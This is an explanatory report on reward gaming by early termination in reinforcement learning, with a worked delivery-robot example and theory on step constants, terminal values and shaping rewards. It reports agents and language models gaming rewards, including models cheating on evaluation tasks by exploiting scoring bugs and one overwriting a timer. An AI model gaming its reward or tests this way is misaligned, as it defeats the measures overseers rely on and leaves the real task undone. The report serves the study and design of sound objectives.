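# Reward gaming through early termination: when a proxy cost leaves out the task

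## What reward gaming is, and the terms needed to describe it

Reward gaming is a failure of machine-learning systems in which an agent improves the score its designers measure while doing worse at the task they wanted done. In one version, an agent that is penalised for every bad state it visits can reduce its total penalty by ending the attempt early, since no penalties are added after the attempt ends. If nothing in the score depends on whether the task was completed, stopping immediately may give the best score.

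### Episodes, returns and costs

The failure arises mostly in reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Consider a robot that has to carry a parcel across a warehouse. A *state* describes the robot's situation at one moment, including which square it is on, how much charge its battery holds and whether it still has the parcel. An *action* is anything it can do in that state, such as rolling one square north, waiting or switching itself off. A *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "Go north, and east if something blocks the way." Some policies choose partly at random. After each action, the robot's surroundings produce a new state and a reward. When these depend only on the current state and action, researchers call the setup a Markov decision process.

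An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from a starting state until the task ends or time runs out. When the task itself ends, the agent is in a *terminal state*. For the robot, "parcel handed over" is one terminal state and "switched off in the aisle" may be another. Textbooks often treat the ending as entry into an *absorbing state*, which the agent never leaves and where it receives zero reward at every step, so that one formula covers both long and short episodes.

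The *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode. Designers often discount it, which means multiplying each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step counts as 8.1. Discounting also keeps endless sums finite. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. A *cost* is a reward with its sign reversed, so a cost of 2 is a reward of −2, and an agent that minimises its total cost maximises its return.

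In a *variable-horizon task*, the agent's behaviour affects how long the episode lasts. The sign of the step rewards matters here, unlike in a fixed-length task, because the agent receives zero reward after the episode ends. An agent that receives a positive reward at every step gains by prolonging the episode (survival bias), and one that receives a negative reward at every step gains by ending it sooner (termination bias).

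### Cost features and the proxy objective

A *cost feature* is a measured property of states or steps that the designer wants less of, such as time elapsed or hazardous squares entered. Write fᵢ for the amount of feature i that builds up over an episode, and wᵢ for the weight the designer puts on it. The total cost is then

C = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

and the agent's return is −C. The weights work as exchange rates. If one hazardous square weighs as much as several minutes, the robot should accept a detour of up to that length to avoid it.

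*Learning to Learn in Simulation* (2019) provides a small real example, in which an agent trains a second model. Its reward function subtracts a penalty for behaviour that the agent should use sparingly, such as asking the user for input, and a further 0.08 for every step, which adds up to about 1 over a whole episode. The function also rewards the agent for improving the second model. Without that positive reward, only the penalties would remain, and because their weights and features are never negative, no episode could score higher than one that ended before anything happened.

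Designers still have good reasons to use such features. A clock and a map of hazards provide a number at every step, whereas checking that the right person got the parcel in good condition may take a human and happens only once, at the end, if at all. A reward for completion alone can also leave out things that matter. A robot that gets one point for leaving a maze and nothing otherwise, with no discounting, has no reason to hurry, and subtracting a point per step fixes that. The features also rank attempts well when the task is completed. If two robots both deliver the parcel, the one that took less time and crossed fewer hazards did the better job.

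A penalty per step works in the maze because only the exit ends the episode, so the robot minimises its total penalty by getting out as quickly as possible. If the robot also has an off switch, it can reduce the penalty by shutting itself down before it reaches the exit. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, makes a related point about shaping rewards, which are intermediate rewards that researchers add to give an agent feedback before it reaches the goal. These can make an otherwise intractable task learnable, but they also replace the true objective with a proxy.

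The *true objective* is what the designer wants, including completion of the task. Here, the designer wants the parcel delivered quickly and without crossing hazards. The *proxy objective* is the measurable quantity that training pushes up, which here is −C.

### Reward gaming and specification gaming

Reward gaming means raising the proxy objective in a way that lowers the true one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It calls a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. Versions of the paper use "reward hacking" and "reward gaming" interchangeably. The NeurIPS version is titled *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* but uses "reward hacking" in its abstract, while the abstract of a workshop version uses "reward gaming".

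Reward gaming is a kind of *specification gaming*, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define, in a DeepMind article of that name, as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had collected around 60 examples by then. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. In another, a boat in the racing game Coast Runners received a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Finishing the race would have ended this reward, so the boat gained by continuing, the opposite of a robot that gains by quitting.

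Both cases are also reward gaming, because the reward function left something out. But a task specification in DeepMind's sense includes more than the reward function, such as the training environment and assumptions about it that never occurred to the designer. For example, a simulated walker exploited the simulator's physics by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. Specification gaming can also happen without reinforcement learning. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the research institute MIRI, cites image models trained on labelled chest scans to detect pneumonia. The models picked out scans from hospitals with higher pneumonia rates, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

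Dharna and colleagues classify cases by what needs fixing. If the reward is flawed, the designer has to change what the agent is rewarded for; if the environment allows too much, the designer has to fix a bug or enforce an implicit constraint. They add that the boundary is fuzzy. The quitting robot is a borderline case, because its designer could either penalize undelivered parcels or remove the off switch.

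### The disagreement over "reward hacking"

Some sources arrange these terms differently. Dharna and colleagues treat reward hacking and specification gaming as the same thing. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) does too at first, but then lists specification gaming as one of six categories of reward hacking, which reverses the order above. Rogero uses "reward hacking" most broadly, saying it can occur wherever one measure stands in for another.

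Some of these differences are only in labelling, but the dispute over whether the term requires a training process matters more. The US standards agency NIST describes reward hacking as a training problem in which models converge on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the term to language models that cheat on the evaluator's test tasks, for instance by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. METR acknowledges in a footnote that the models receive no reward for those scores, and interprets the cheating as a habit learned in training. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) note both usages and measure what they call "deployment-time specification gaming", which they define as an action that developers or users did not intend and that scores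 highly on some evaluation function.

The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* proposes two terms. "Misspecified-reward exploitation" happens when training reinforces behaviour that the developers wish their reward function had not favoured. "Task gaming" happens when a model cheats on a task that someone has given it in words. Either can occur without the other. For example, a model may learn flattery from a flawed reward without cheating on any task, and training on documents about reward hacking can make a model cheat with no flawed reward involved. The distinction matters for repairs because correcting the reward function will not remove a habit that came from somewhere else. The essay's reservation about METR's footnote seems right, because a model that cheats on a test may have been rewarded for cheating in training, but it could also have learned to cheat in another way.

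Sources also disagree about how to classify interference with the process that generates the reward. Skalse and colleagues credit earlier work with distinguishing reward gaming from *reward tampering*, in which the agent corrupts that process, but they find the distinction somewhat imprecise. Turner, in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, complains that "reward hacking" has covered both since 2016, and argues that researchers have almost always observed the gaming kind. A commenter there raises a hard case in which a model, told to minimise the time a function took to compute, overwrote the timer so that it returned zeros. Another commenter would count the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, rather than as part of the function. A robot that switches itself off does not alter the meter, so its behaviour counts as gaming under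 either reading.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, a reference behaviour that the designer could have used instead. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that the base policy visits, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy did. This definition fits cost features rather well. If the base policy nearly always delivers, time and hazards may closely track the quality of its work, but the proxy can still go badly wrong on an action that policy hardly ever takes, such as switching off. Oddly, though, a robot that quits need not count as hacking if the base policy never delivered anything either.

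The rest of this report uses "reward hacking" and "reward gaming" interchangeably. Both mean that an agent does better on the objective its training optimised but worse on the true objective. When nobody outside the developer knows what a model's training rewarded, "specification gaming" is the safer term.

### Who ends the episode

In this report, *early termination* means an agent's own act of ending an episode before the task is done. This requires that the agent have some way to end the episode. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes one that the researchers deliberately added for agents that learn from expert demonstrations in BabyAI, a simulated environment. They appended a special "Done" action to every demonstration so that an agent would perform it when it considered the task complete. Training sped up because the agent got through more episodes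 in the same number of frames. Such an action is harmless if the objective gives the agent no reason to misuse it, and stopping early can even be the honest choice. For example, in coding tasks that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built around one incorrect test, a model could enter a "bailout" command and submit nothing. Gaming the task meant continuing and writing code to satisfy the incorrect test.

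A *termination rule* is the designer's rule for ending an episode. *DeepMimic* (2018), a system that teaches simulated characters to move, confusingly calls its termination rule "early termination". The simulator ends the episode when the character's torso or head touches the ground, and the character gets zero reward for the remaining time. This deters falling because DeepMimic's step rewards are positive. If each step gave a negative reward instead, the same rule would encourage falling.

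Rules that end an episode also give the agent information about the task, even when it cannot see the reward. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) reports this problem in experiments meant to train agents from human judgements alone. To avoid it, the experiments removed every variable-length episode, and in the robotics tasks they replaced the rule that ended the episode at a fall with a penalty.

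Gymnasium is a software library of practice environments. Its documentation page *Handling Time Limits* distinguishes termination, where the task itself reaches an end such as success or a fall, from truncation, where an outside limit cuts the episode off. Learning code should still estimate the reward from the remaining steps after a truncation, but count it as zero after a termination. Code that treats a truncation as a termination ignores the penalties the agent would have kept receiving.

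*Early stopping of training* means halting the learning process, rather than a single episode, and keeping the latest policy. Skalse and colleagues sketch a pattern found in earlier experiments, in which the true reward rises with the proxy and then collapses while the proxy keeps rising. Halting before the collapse would save the better policy. This term can also be confusing, because a 2019 method called "actor early stopping" ends episodes based on a second network's output and lets training continue.

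### Gaming an objective or failing to learn it

An onlooker who sees a robot sitting idle in the aisle may not be able to tell whether idling is the best behavior under a bad objective or the robot has failed to optimize a good one.

A standard exercise called continuous mountain car shows the second possibility. A weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. According to Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous*, it earns 100 points at the top and loses 0.1 times the square of its push at every step, for at most 999 steps. Full force is a push of 1, so the car can lose at most 99.9 points. Without discounting, reaching the top therefore always scores higher than standing still, which scores zero. Yet *MountainCarContinuous v0*, an older description of the task, warns that an agent which doesn't reach the target soon enough will conclude that "it is better not to move". That conclusion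 is false under the car's own objective, and the agent draws it because it has no experience of reaching the top.

To find out why an agent quits early, we can compare the proxy scores for quitting and for a completed attempt. The objective is at fault if quitting scores higher, and the learning is at fault if it scores lower. A completed attempt may be hard to get when no agent has ever finished the task. The comparison doesn't require the best possible policy because, as Skalse and colleagues note, agents often game a proxy without getting near its optimum.

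A bug can produce the same idleness. Many programs that learn a reward function from demonstrations wrongly fix the value of terminal states at zero, which biases the agent towards ending episodes or prolonging them, depending on the sign of the learned rewards. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic environments, includes two tasks for detecting this bias. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out or leave early. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. A program biased towards leaving does well on the −1 task, where leaving is correct, and badly on the +1 task.

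Telling these cases apart matters because a remedy for one can make the other worse. More exploration or a better algorithm should get the car up its hill. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find a loophole in a slightly wrong specification that a poorer one would miss. If a robot has an off switch and is penalized for every step, the same improvement is therefore likely to make it quit sooner and more reliably.

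## A worked example: a delivery robot that quits to avoid penalties

This example is made up, and its numbers are small enough to check by hand. A robot has to carry a parcel across a warehouse floor divided into square cells, and there is a puddle between the robot and the delivery point. The designer wants the robot to deliver quickly and stay out of the water, so the proxy cost is 1 for every wet cell the robot enters plus 0.1 for every step, including steps spent waiting.

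An attempt ends when the robot hands over the parcel, when it leaves through an exit beside its starting cell, or after 20 steps. None of these endings adds a reward or cost, and there is no discounting for now.

Four policies are enough to show the problem. The robot can drive straight through the puddle, which takes 6 steps and crosses 4 wet cells. It can take a 10-step detour that crosses only 1 wet cell. It can leave by the exit on its first step, or stand still on a dry cell until time runs out. The designer values a delivery at 10 and no delivery at 0, so the true objective is that value minus the same cost.

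| Policy | Steps | Wet cells | Proxy cost | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver directly | 6 | 4 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Deliver by the detour | 10 | 1 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Leave by the exit | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Stand still | 20 | 0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |

The detour is the best policy under the true objective, but the exit has the lowest proxy cost. A robot trained successfully on the proxy will therefore exit with the parcel still on board. This avoids 1.9 in penalties but leaves the designer 8.1 worse off.

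### Where the proxy goes wrong

The proxy ranks the two delivery routes correctly. The detour beats the direct route by 2.6 on both the proxy and the true objective, because both routes earn the same 10 for delivery. The ranking fails only when we compare delivering with not delivering, since neither cost feature records whether the parcel arrived.

The flaw is easy to miss in records of human drivers who always deliver, because in those records every extra unit of proxy cost goes with exactly one unit less of true value.

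Changing the weights doesn't help either. Leaving by the exit takes fewer steps and enters fewer wet cells than either route, so it has the lowest total penalty for any positive weights. A negative weight would reward the robot for something the designer doesn't want. If steps were rewarded, the robot would do best by standing still, and if wet cells were rewarded, it would do best by driving around in the puddle until time ran out.

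Like the step penalty in the earlier maze, this cost function would work if the robot could stop the penalties only by finishing the task, with no warehouse exit or time limit. Planning research often relies on this condition. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, describe the standard "stochastic shortest path" problem, in which an agent minimises the expected cost of reaching a goal and gets no separate reward for reaching it. The definition requires that some policy reach the goal with certainty from every state, and that any policy which might never reach it have an infinite expected cost. In the warehouse, the exit cuts the cost of failure from infinity to 0.1, and the time limit cuts the cost of idling to 2.0.

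*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports the same dependence in simulated tasks. Negative step rewards worked well when completing the task was the only way to end an episode, but they lowered the success rate in a task that could also end in other ways.

A designer can also add an exit by accident. If a simulator ends the episode whenever a robot hits something, the robot can quit by crashing and take only one collision penalty. A collision can be worth the penalty even if it doesn't end the episode. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target while avoiding two pillars. The paper argues that when every step is penalized, the policy with the lowest total penalty enters an obstacle wherever that adds less penalty than a detour.

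### Adding a constant to every step

Since the penalties drive the robot to the exit, the designer might try to offset them by adding a constant c to the reward at every step. The four returns then become:

- direct delivery: −4.6 + 6c
- detour: −2.0 + 10c
- exit: −0.1 + c
- standing still: −2.0 + 20c

| c | Direct | Detour | Exit | Stand still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.6 | −2.0 | −0.1 | −2.0 |
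| 0.05 | −4.3 | −1.5 | −0.05 | −1.0 |
| 0.1 | −4.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −3.1 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 3.0 |

Quitting beats the detour when −0.1 + c is greater than −2.0 + 10c, which holds for every c below 1.9/9, or about 0.211. A larger constant makes the detour better than quitting, but standing still is then well ahead of both. Standing still ties with the detour at c = 0 and collects the constant ten more times, so it beats the detour for every c above 0. Quitting is best when c is below 0.1 and standing still is best when c is above 0.1, so no constant makes delivery optimal.

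A negative constant makes the problem worse by widening the exit's lead over the detour. Below −0.65, it also makes the direct route through the water score better than the detour, because the penalty per step is then large enough to favor the shorter route.

*Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) shows similar extremes in a common classroom exercise. A robot moves through a small grid with two exits, one worth +1 and the other −1, and each move slips sideways one time in five. If the reward per step is below −1.6284, the best policy generally heads for the nearest exit, even the one worth −1. If it is above 0, the best policy is never to leave. For a wide range of values in between, the best policy heads for the +1 exit, so a designer can find a step reward that works in this grid. This range exists because the good exit gives a higher reward than the bad one, whereas in the warehouse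 the delivery point and the exit both give zero reward.

*Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) gives a correction, applied at the end of the episode, that preserves the original ranking of policies when a constant shifts the rewards and episodes vary in length. The correction would not help with the delivery robot, because quitting already ranks highest under its original rewards.

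### How large a bonus or a charge has to be

The proxy needs a term for completion, such as a bonus B that the robot receives when it delivers. The detour then returns B − 2.0, which beats the exit's −0.1 if B is greater than 1.9. This assumes that the robot has found the detour. If it has found only the direct route, B must be greater than 4.5, so a bonus large enough for the best policy may be too small for the policies that training finds first.

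A bonus just above the threshold can also fail if the puddle grows. With B = 2, the robot takes the detour as long as the puddle stays the same size. If the water spreads so that the detour crosses two wet cells, a delivery costs 3.0 and returns −1.0, so the robot quits, even though the delivery would still be worth 7.0 to the designer. Setting B to 10, the true value of a delivery, makes the proxy identical to the true objective. The robot then quits only if a delivery would cost more than 10.1, which is when the designer would want it to quit.

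The designer could instead add a penalty for ending an attempt without delivering. A penalty at the exit must again exceed 1.9 to make quitting worse than the detour, and 4.5 to make it worse than the direct route. But if the penalty applies only at the exit, the robot can avoid it by standing still until the attempt times out. That has a cost of 2.0, which ties with the detour and is 2.6 less than the direct route, so time-outs need a penalty too. Once every undelivered ending has the same penalty, the effect is the same as that of a delivery bonus of that size, because the total costs under the two schemes differ by the same amount for every policy.

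Kolobov and colleagues interpret such a charge as a penalty for giving up. They imagine someone with an expensive ticket for a concert in another city who remembers it only on the day. A business jet would almost certainly get there on time, and an ordinary flight with a layover might not. Since missing the concert only wastes the price of the ticket, it can be rational to take the ordinary flight. In their model, the agent stops and incurs a penalty D whenever the expected cost of reaching the goal is D or more. For the delivery robot, D has to exceed 2.0. This matches the threshold above, because a robot that leaves by the exit incurs 0.1 for the step plus a charge of 1.9.

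Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, state a rule that works even if the designer doesn't know the routes in advance. If the bonus is larger than the difference between the highest and lowest possible cost scores, every attempt that reaches the goal outranks every attempt that doesn't. In the warehouse, an attempt costs at most 22 (20 steps, all into wet cells) and at least 0.1, so a bonus above 21.9 is always enough, though this is more than eleven times what the detour needs.

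The rule guarantees a ranking only of single attempts. When chance affects the outcome, a low-penalty policy that delivers less often can still score higher on average than a high-penalty policy that delivers more often. With a bonus of 22, another result in the same paper implies that the low-penalty policy can score higher only if it delivers at least about half as often as the other.

Another option is to rank policies by their probability of reaching the goal and use cost only to break ties, which avoids having to choose a number. This picks the detour, since both routes always deliver and the detour has the lower cost. Freire and colleagues object that such criteria allow no real compromise between cost and success. A robot that followed one would cross any amount of water to raise its chance of delivery from 99% to 99.1%. That may be right for a mountain rescue, but it makes little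 sense for delivering parcels.

Discounting raises the bonus the robot needs, because most of the costs come before the delivery. Suppose γ = 0.9, the detour's one wet cell comes on move 5, and the bonus arrives on move 10. The ten step costs add to 0.651 and the wet cell counts as 0.9⁴, or 0.656, for a total of 1.307. Leaving by the exit still costs 0.1, because it happens on the first move. The bonus is discounted to 0.9⁹, or 38.7%, of its face value, so it has to exceed (1.307 − 0.1)/0.387, or about 3.1.

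With discounting, the bonus can also be too large. If the direct route's wet cells come on moves 2 to 5, any bonus above about 11.1 makes the direct route score better than the detour, because the bonus arrives four steps earlier and is discounted less. The supposedly safe bonus of 22 would send the robot through the puddle. Even the correct value of 10 leaves the detour ahead by only about 0.2.

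With a charge, the problem is instead that the robot can delay it. If the robot waits until move 20, discounting reduces the charge to about 14% of its full value, whether the attempt ends at the exit or by running out of time. The charge must therefore exceed about 3.2 to make the detour the best policy, whereas 1.9 was enough without discounting.

### Quitting when the objective is correct

In the example so far, quitting was the best policy under the proxy, which makes this a *wrong optimum*. The robot can also fall into a *learning trap*, as the car at the foot of its hill did. In that case, delivery scores highest under the objective, but the robot's experience makes quitting look better.

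Take the bonus of 10, with no discounting. A fully trained robot earns 8.0 by the detour. A beginner bumps around in the puddle, delivers in 5% of its attempts and pays an average cost of 5 per attempt. Its expected return from trying is

0.05 × 10 − 5 = −4.5

and its return from quitting is −0.1. Quitting is the better choice for a robot that will never improve. At the same average cost, the beginner would have to deliver more than 49% of the time before trying paid off, and it can't get that good without practice. If training moves it towards whatever has worked best so far, it will practise less and less.

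*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) shows both failures in one small grid. The agent gets 10 for reaching a goal eight steps away and loses 0.1 on each earlier step. Falling into either of two pits, the nearer of which is four steps away, ends the episode and normally carries a penalty of 10. Jueng changed this penalty into a reward of 5 and trained the agent ten times with Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each cell. All ten agents ended up in a pit.

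The grid is small enough to compute the best policy exactly, and that policy still went to the goal. Jueng had at first mistaken the agents' behavior for reward gaming, which it resembles. With a discount factor of 0.95, the goal was worth 6.38 from the start and a pit about 4.0. The agents had found the nearby pit first, and because it ended the episode, they rarely got far enough to learn about the goal. When Jueng raised the pit reward to 20, all ten agents again went to a pit, but now that was optimal. The optimal policy switches from the goal to a pit at a pit reward of 7.774.

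In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) tested agents on a grid with an invisible path. A step off the path sends the agent back, and reaching the end gives a reward of 1. An agent has to make mistakes to find the path. Without any penalty, six network designs succeeded in 6% to 20% of attempts. The researchers then added a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path. The best policy stayed the same, because an agent that knows the path never incurs the penalty, but the success rate of every design fell to zero. The agents learned to stay on cells they knew to be safe until the 128-step limit ended the episode, much like the robot that stands still on a dry cell.

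Exploration bonuses, small rewards for reaching unfamiliar states, got them moving again. Two of the designs then succeeded in 55% to 59% of attempts, about as often as they did with the bonuses and no penalty. For one of these designs, a bonus only 0.3 times the size of the penalty worked as well as another kind 2.6 times its size, so the bonus evidently did not have to exceed the penalty. Malegaonkar and colleagues also tried a matching penalty in a second task. It caused no collapse there, which they attribute to the lack of a comparable penalty-free state to wait in.

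The same remedy would probably help the delivery robot with the bonus of 10 in place, because exploring would raise the robot's delivery rate and eventually uncover the detour. Under the original proxy, it would only help the robot find the exit. An exploration bonus is also a reward, so a large, permanent one can change which policy is best.

The designer could instead make the delivery bonus so large that even a robot that has just started learning does better by trying to deliver than by quitting. At a 5% delivery rate and an average cost of 5, the bonus must be above 98. A bonus that large does no harm without discounting, but with γ = 0.9 the robot starts driving through the puddle at a much smaller bonus.

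Removing the penalties at first would also work in principle, because an untrained robot would then average 0.5 from trying and 0 from quitting. But it would get no feedback in 19 out of 20 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this problem sparse reward and discusses it separately from reward hacking. The designer would also have to restore the penalties later, or the robot would never learn to avoid the water.

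Penalties can be heaviest for untrained agents even when nobody intends it. In some forms of imitation learning, a second network scores the agent on how closely its behavior resembles an expert's. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) explain in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that an untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert, so one such method gives mostly negative rewards early in training. Agents then commonly end their episodes early to avoid further penalties.

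We can't always tell which failure has occurred. Irpan (2018) describes an agent that a coworker was training to navigate a room. The episode ended if the agent walked out of bounds, with no penalty for doing so, and the agent learned to leave as quickly as possible. Irpan explains that "negative reward was plentiful, positive reward was too hard to achieve". This sounds like a trap, since a positive reward was available, but we would need the actual numbers to know whether reaching it would have given a higher total reward than leaving. Irpan heard the story second-hand and had seen no video of it. He also thinks that reward hacking is the exception and that agents much more often get stuck on a poor policy because they explored badly.

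### How far a made-up example goes

The arithmetic shows that a sensible-looking cost function that ranks every delivery correctly can still make quitting the best policy, even when the simulator has no bugs and the learning algorithm works correctly. The exit doesn't have to be right beside the start. At 0.1 per step, quitting has a lower total cost than the detour whenever the robot can reach an exit in fewer than 20 dry steps.

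*DERAIL* compares its small diagnostic tasks to unit tests in software, which are fast and can isolate one fault but are less realistic than a test of the whole system. The delivery robot example has the same strengths and weakness. Its designer left out a reward for completion because the example required it, but many real designers include one, and some tasks can't be ended early. We would have to examine real designs to find out how often they combine a low-penalty exit with no adequate reward for finishing.

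## Theory: why choosing when to stop distorts a sum of costs

A total cost depends on how bad each step is and how many steps there are. An agent that can't change the number of steps can lower the total only by making the steps better. The delivery robot could change the number of steps, so whether it quit or stood still depended on the general level of the step rewards, which a designer might think is arbitrary.

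### Why the length of an episode matters

Take an episode of T steps with no discounting and a return of G, and add a constant c to every reward. The new return is

(r₁ + c) + (r₂ + c) + … + (r_T + c) = G + cT

so the return changes by c times the length of the episode. Now compare two episodes, A and B, that start in the same state. The gap between their returns was G_A − G_B, and it becomes

G_A − G_B + c(T_A − T_B)

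If the two are equally long, the last term is zero and no constant can change which is better. If they differ in length, a large enough constant of the right sign reverses the order. The order switches at c = (G_B − G_A)/(T_A − T_B), which is the 1.9/9 found earlier for the robot's detour and exit. When chance affects the outcome, the same argument applies to averages, because a policy's expected return changes by c times its expected length.

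*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives this argument with a simple example. An agent in a small grid loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so its best policy is to go straight there. If a constant is added so that each step earns 1 point instead, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Adding a constant does not change the best policy in tasks that never end or that always last the same number of steps.

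Discounting weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. The constant now contributes c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to an episode of T steps. With γ = 0.9 and c = 1, that is 1 for a one-step episode, about 6.5 for ten steps and 10 for an endless one. Two long episodes therefore receive nearly the same total from the constant, but an agent that quits at once still receives far less than one that continues.

### What a value of zero after the end implies

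An absorbing state that gives zero reward forever makes all episodes formally the same length, but it doesn't stop an added constant c from changing the ranking of policies. The designer adds c only to the steps before the end, and the ranking would stay the same only if the absorbing state also received c at every step.

Assigning zero value to the time after termination is therefore a judgement about what that time is worth. Suppose every step before termination gives a reward of −1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Continuing forever has a value of −100, so terminating, with a value of 0, raises the agent's return by 100. If every step gives a reward of +1 instead, terminating lowers the return by 100.

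This judgement is built into a common learning rule. Many algorithms keep an estimate V(s) of the return an agent can expect from state s onward. After each step they move the estimate towards a target, y, made from the reward just received and the estimated value of the next state, s′:

- y = r + γV(s′), if the episode continues
- y = r, if the episode ends at s′

The second line sets the value after termination to zero. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, points out that software libraries generally use zero because it seems uninformative, although it is neutral only if rewards average about zero. When all rewards are negative, zero overvalues every ending, including failures, so the agent returns to them. It undervalues them when all rewards are positive, so an agent that has succeeded may keep looking for something better.

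Kobayashi thinks overvaluing termination is a more dangerous mistake than undervaluing it, because undervaluing it only encourages exploration. That seems right for a robot whose episodes mostly end in failure. It is less convincing when episodes can end only in success, because an agent that avoids ending the episode never does its job.

It is sometimes correct to count zero cost after the end. The true objective in the delivery example also does this, since a parked robot takes up no more of the designer's time and enters no more puddles.

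Where zero is wrong, the designer can give the absorbing state a reward of its own, r_abs. Receiving r_abs at every step forever is worth r_abs/(1 − γ), so the return from the last ordinary step becomes

R_T = r_T + γ·r_abs/(1 − γ)

Kostrikov and colleagues use this correction in imitation learning. They let the network that scores the agent learn r_abs from the expert's demonstrations instead of fixing it at zero. They found that having the algorithm learn the absorbing state's value step by step was much more stable than putting the formula straight into the learning target.

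Their encoding gives the network the same input for every absorbing state, so r_abs can reflect whether the expert's episodes end but not how they end. Only the reward for the last ordinary step can distinguish a delivery from an exit. A single r_abs shared by both endings wouldn't be enough for the delivery robot. With γ = 0.9 and r_abs = −0.1, the total cost would be 1.0 for leaving by the exit and about 1.66 for the detour, so the robot would still leave. A much more negative r_abs would make it put off both endings and wait on a dry cell.

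Kostrikov and colleagues also work through a case in which assigning a value of zero after the episode ends is too low. An expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, and the scoring network gives only positive rewards. An imitator could instead go from 1 to 2, go back to 1 once, and then repeat the expert's route. Suppose the network gives the backward move a reward near zero because the expert never makes it. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route still scores higher only if the reward for the first move is below about 2% of the reward for the final one. A fully trained network would give the first move about 63% of the final move's reward, so the imitator scores higher by looping.

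*ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026) describes the same harshness in a real one-tenth-scale car that learns to race around an indoor track. Its reward is its speed minus a penalty for crashing. After most crashes, a separate controller gets the car clear within a few seconds and driving resumes. Standard learning code still treats the crash as the end of the episode and sets all later value to zero. Honda and colleagues call the result a "hidden collision penalty" because it appears nowhere in the reward function.

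They also calculate the size of the error. If recovery takes τ steps, a crash reduces the car's later return by a fraction 1 − γ^τ, in addition to the stated penalty. With γ = 0.99 and a recovery of 20 steps, that is about 18%, whereas the standard code deducts 100%. The error grows as recovery gets faster. Their method uses the estimated value of the state after recovery, discounted by the recovery time. If the car's later return had been negative, the standard code would have given it a hidden bonus for crashing.

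### Shaping rewards and the state where an episode stops

A designer who wants to guide an agent without changing its task can use a special form of shaping reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to do this with a *potential*, a number Φ(s) for each state that might measure how close the state is to the goal. Each move from s to s′ then earns an extra

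F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state of higher potential generally earns a bonus, and moving back brings a penalty of about the same size. Klassen (2016), a lecture on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows why the penalty matters. In an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, a simulated cyclist received a reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away from it. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Under potential-based shaping without discounting, the bonuses and penalties around a circle add up to zero.

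Adding up the shaping rewards over an episode of N steps shows why the best policy survives. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the two ends:

G′ = G + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The last term is the same for every policy that starts in s₀. In a task that never ends, the middle term shrinks to zero as N grows, provided the potential is bounded and γ is below 1. *PlatoLTL* (2026) gives this proof and adds that if the episode stops after finitely many steps, the middle term remains and can bias the policy.

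*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample with two terminal states. Entering the first gives a reward of 0 and entering the second gives 100, so the agent should choose the second. But the potential is 0 at the starting state, 1,000 at the first terminal state and 10 at the second. With shaping, the agent receives 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second, so it picks the wrong one whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

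Even a single terminal potential can distort the agent's incentives if the agent controls when the episode ends. With γ = 0.9, a terminal potential of 100 adds 90 to the return of an episode that stops after one step, but only about 35 if it stops after ten. A positive terminal potential therefore favors stopping early, and a negative one favors stopping late. In an undiscounted task with only one absorbing state, which Klassen lists among the conditions of the original theorem, the leftover term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect how they rank.

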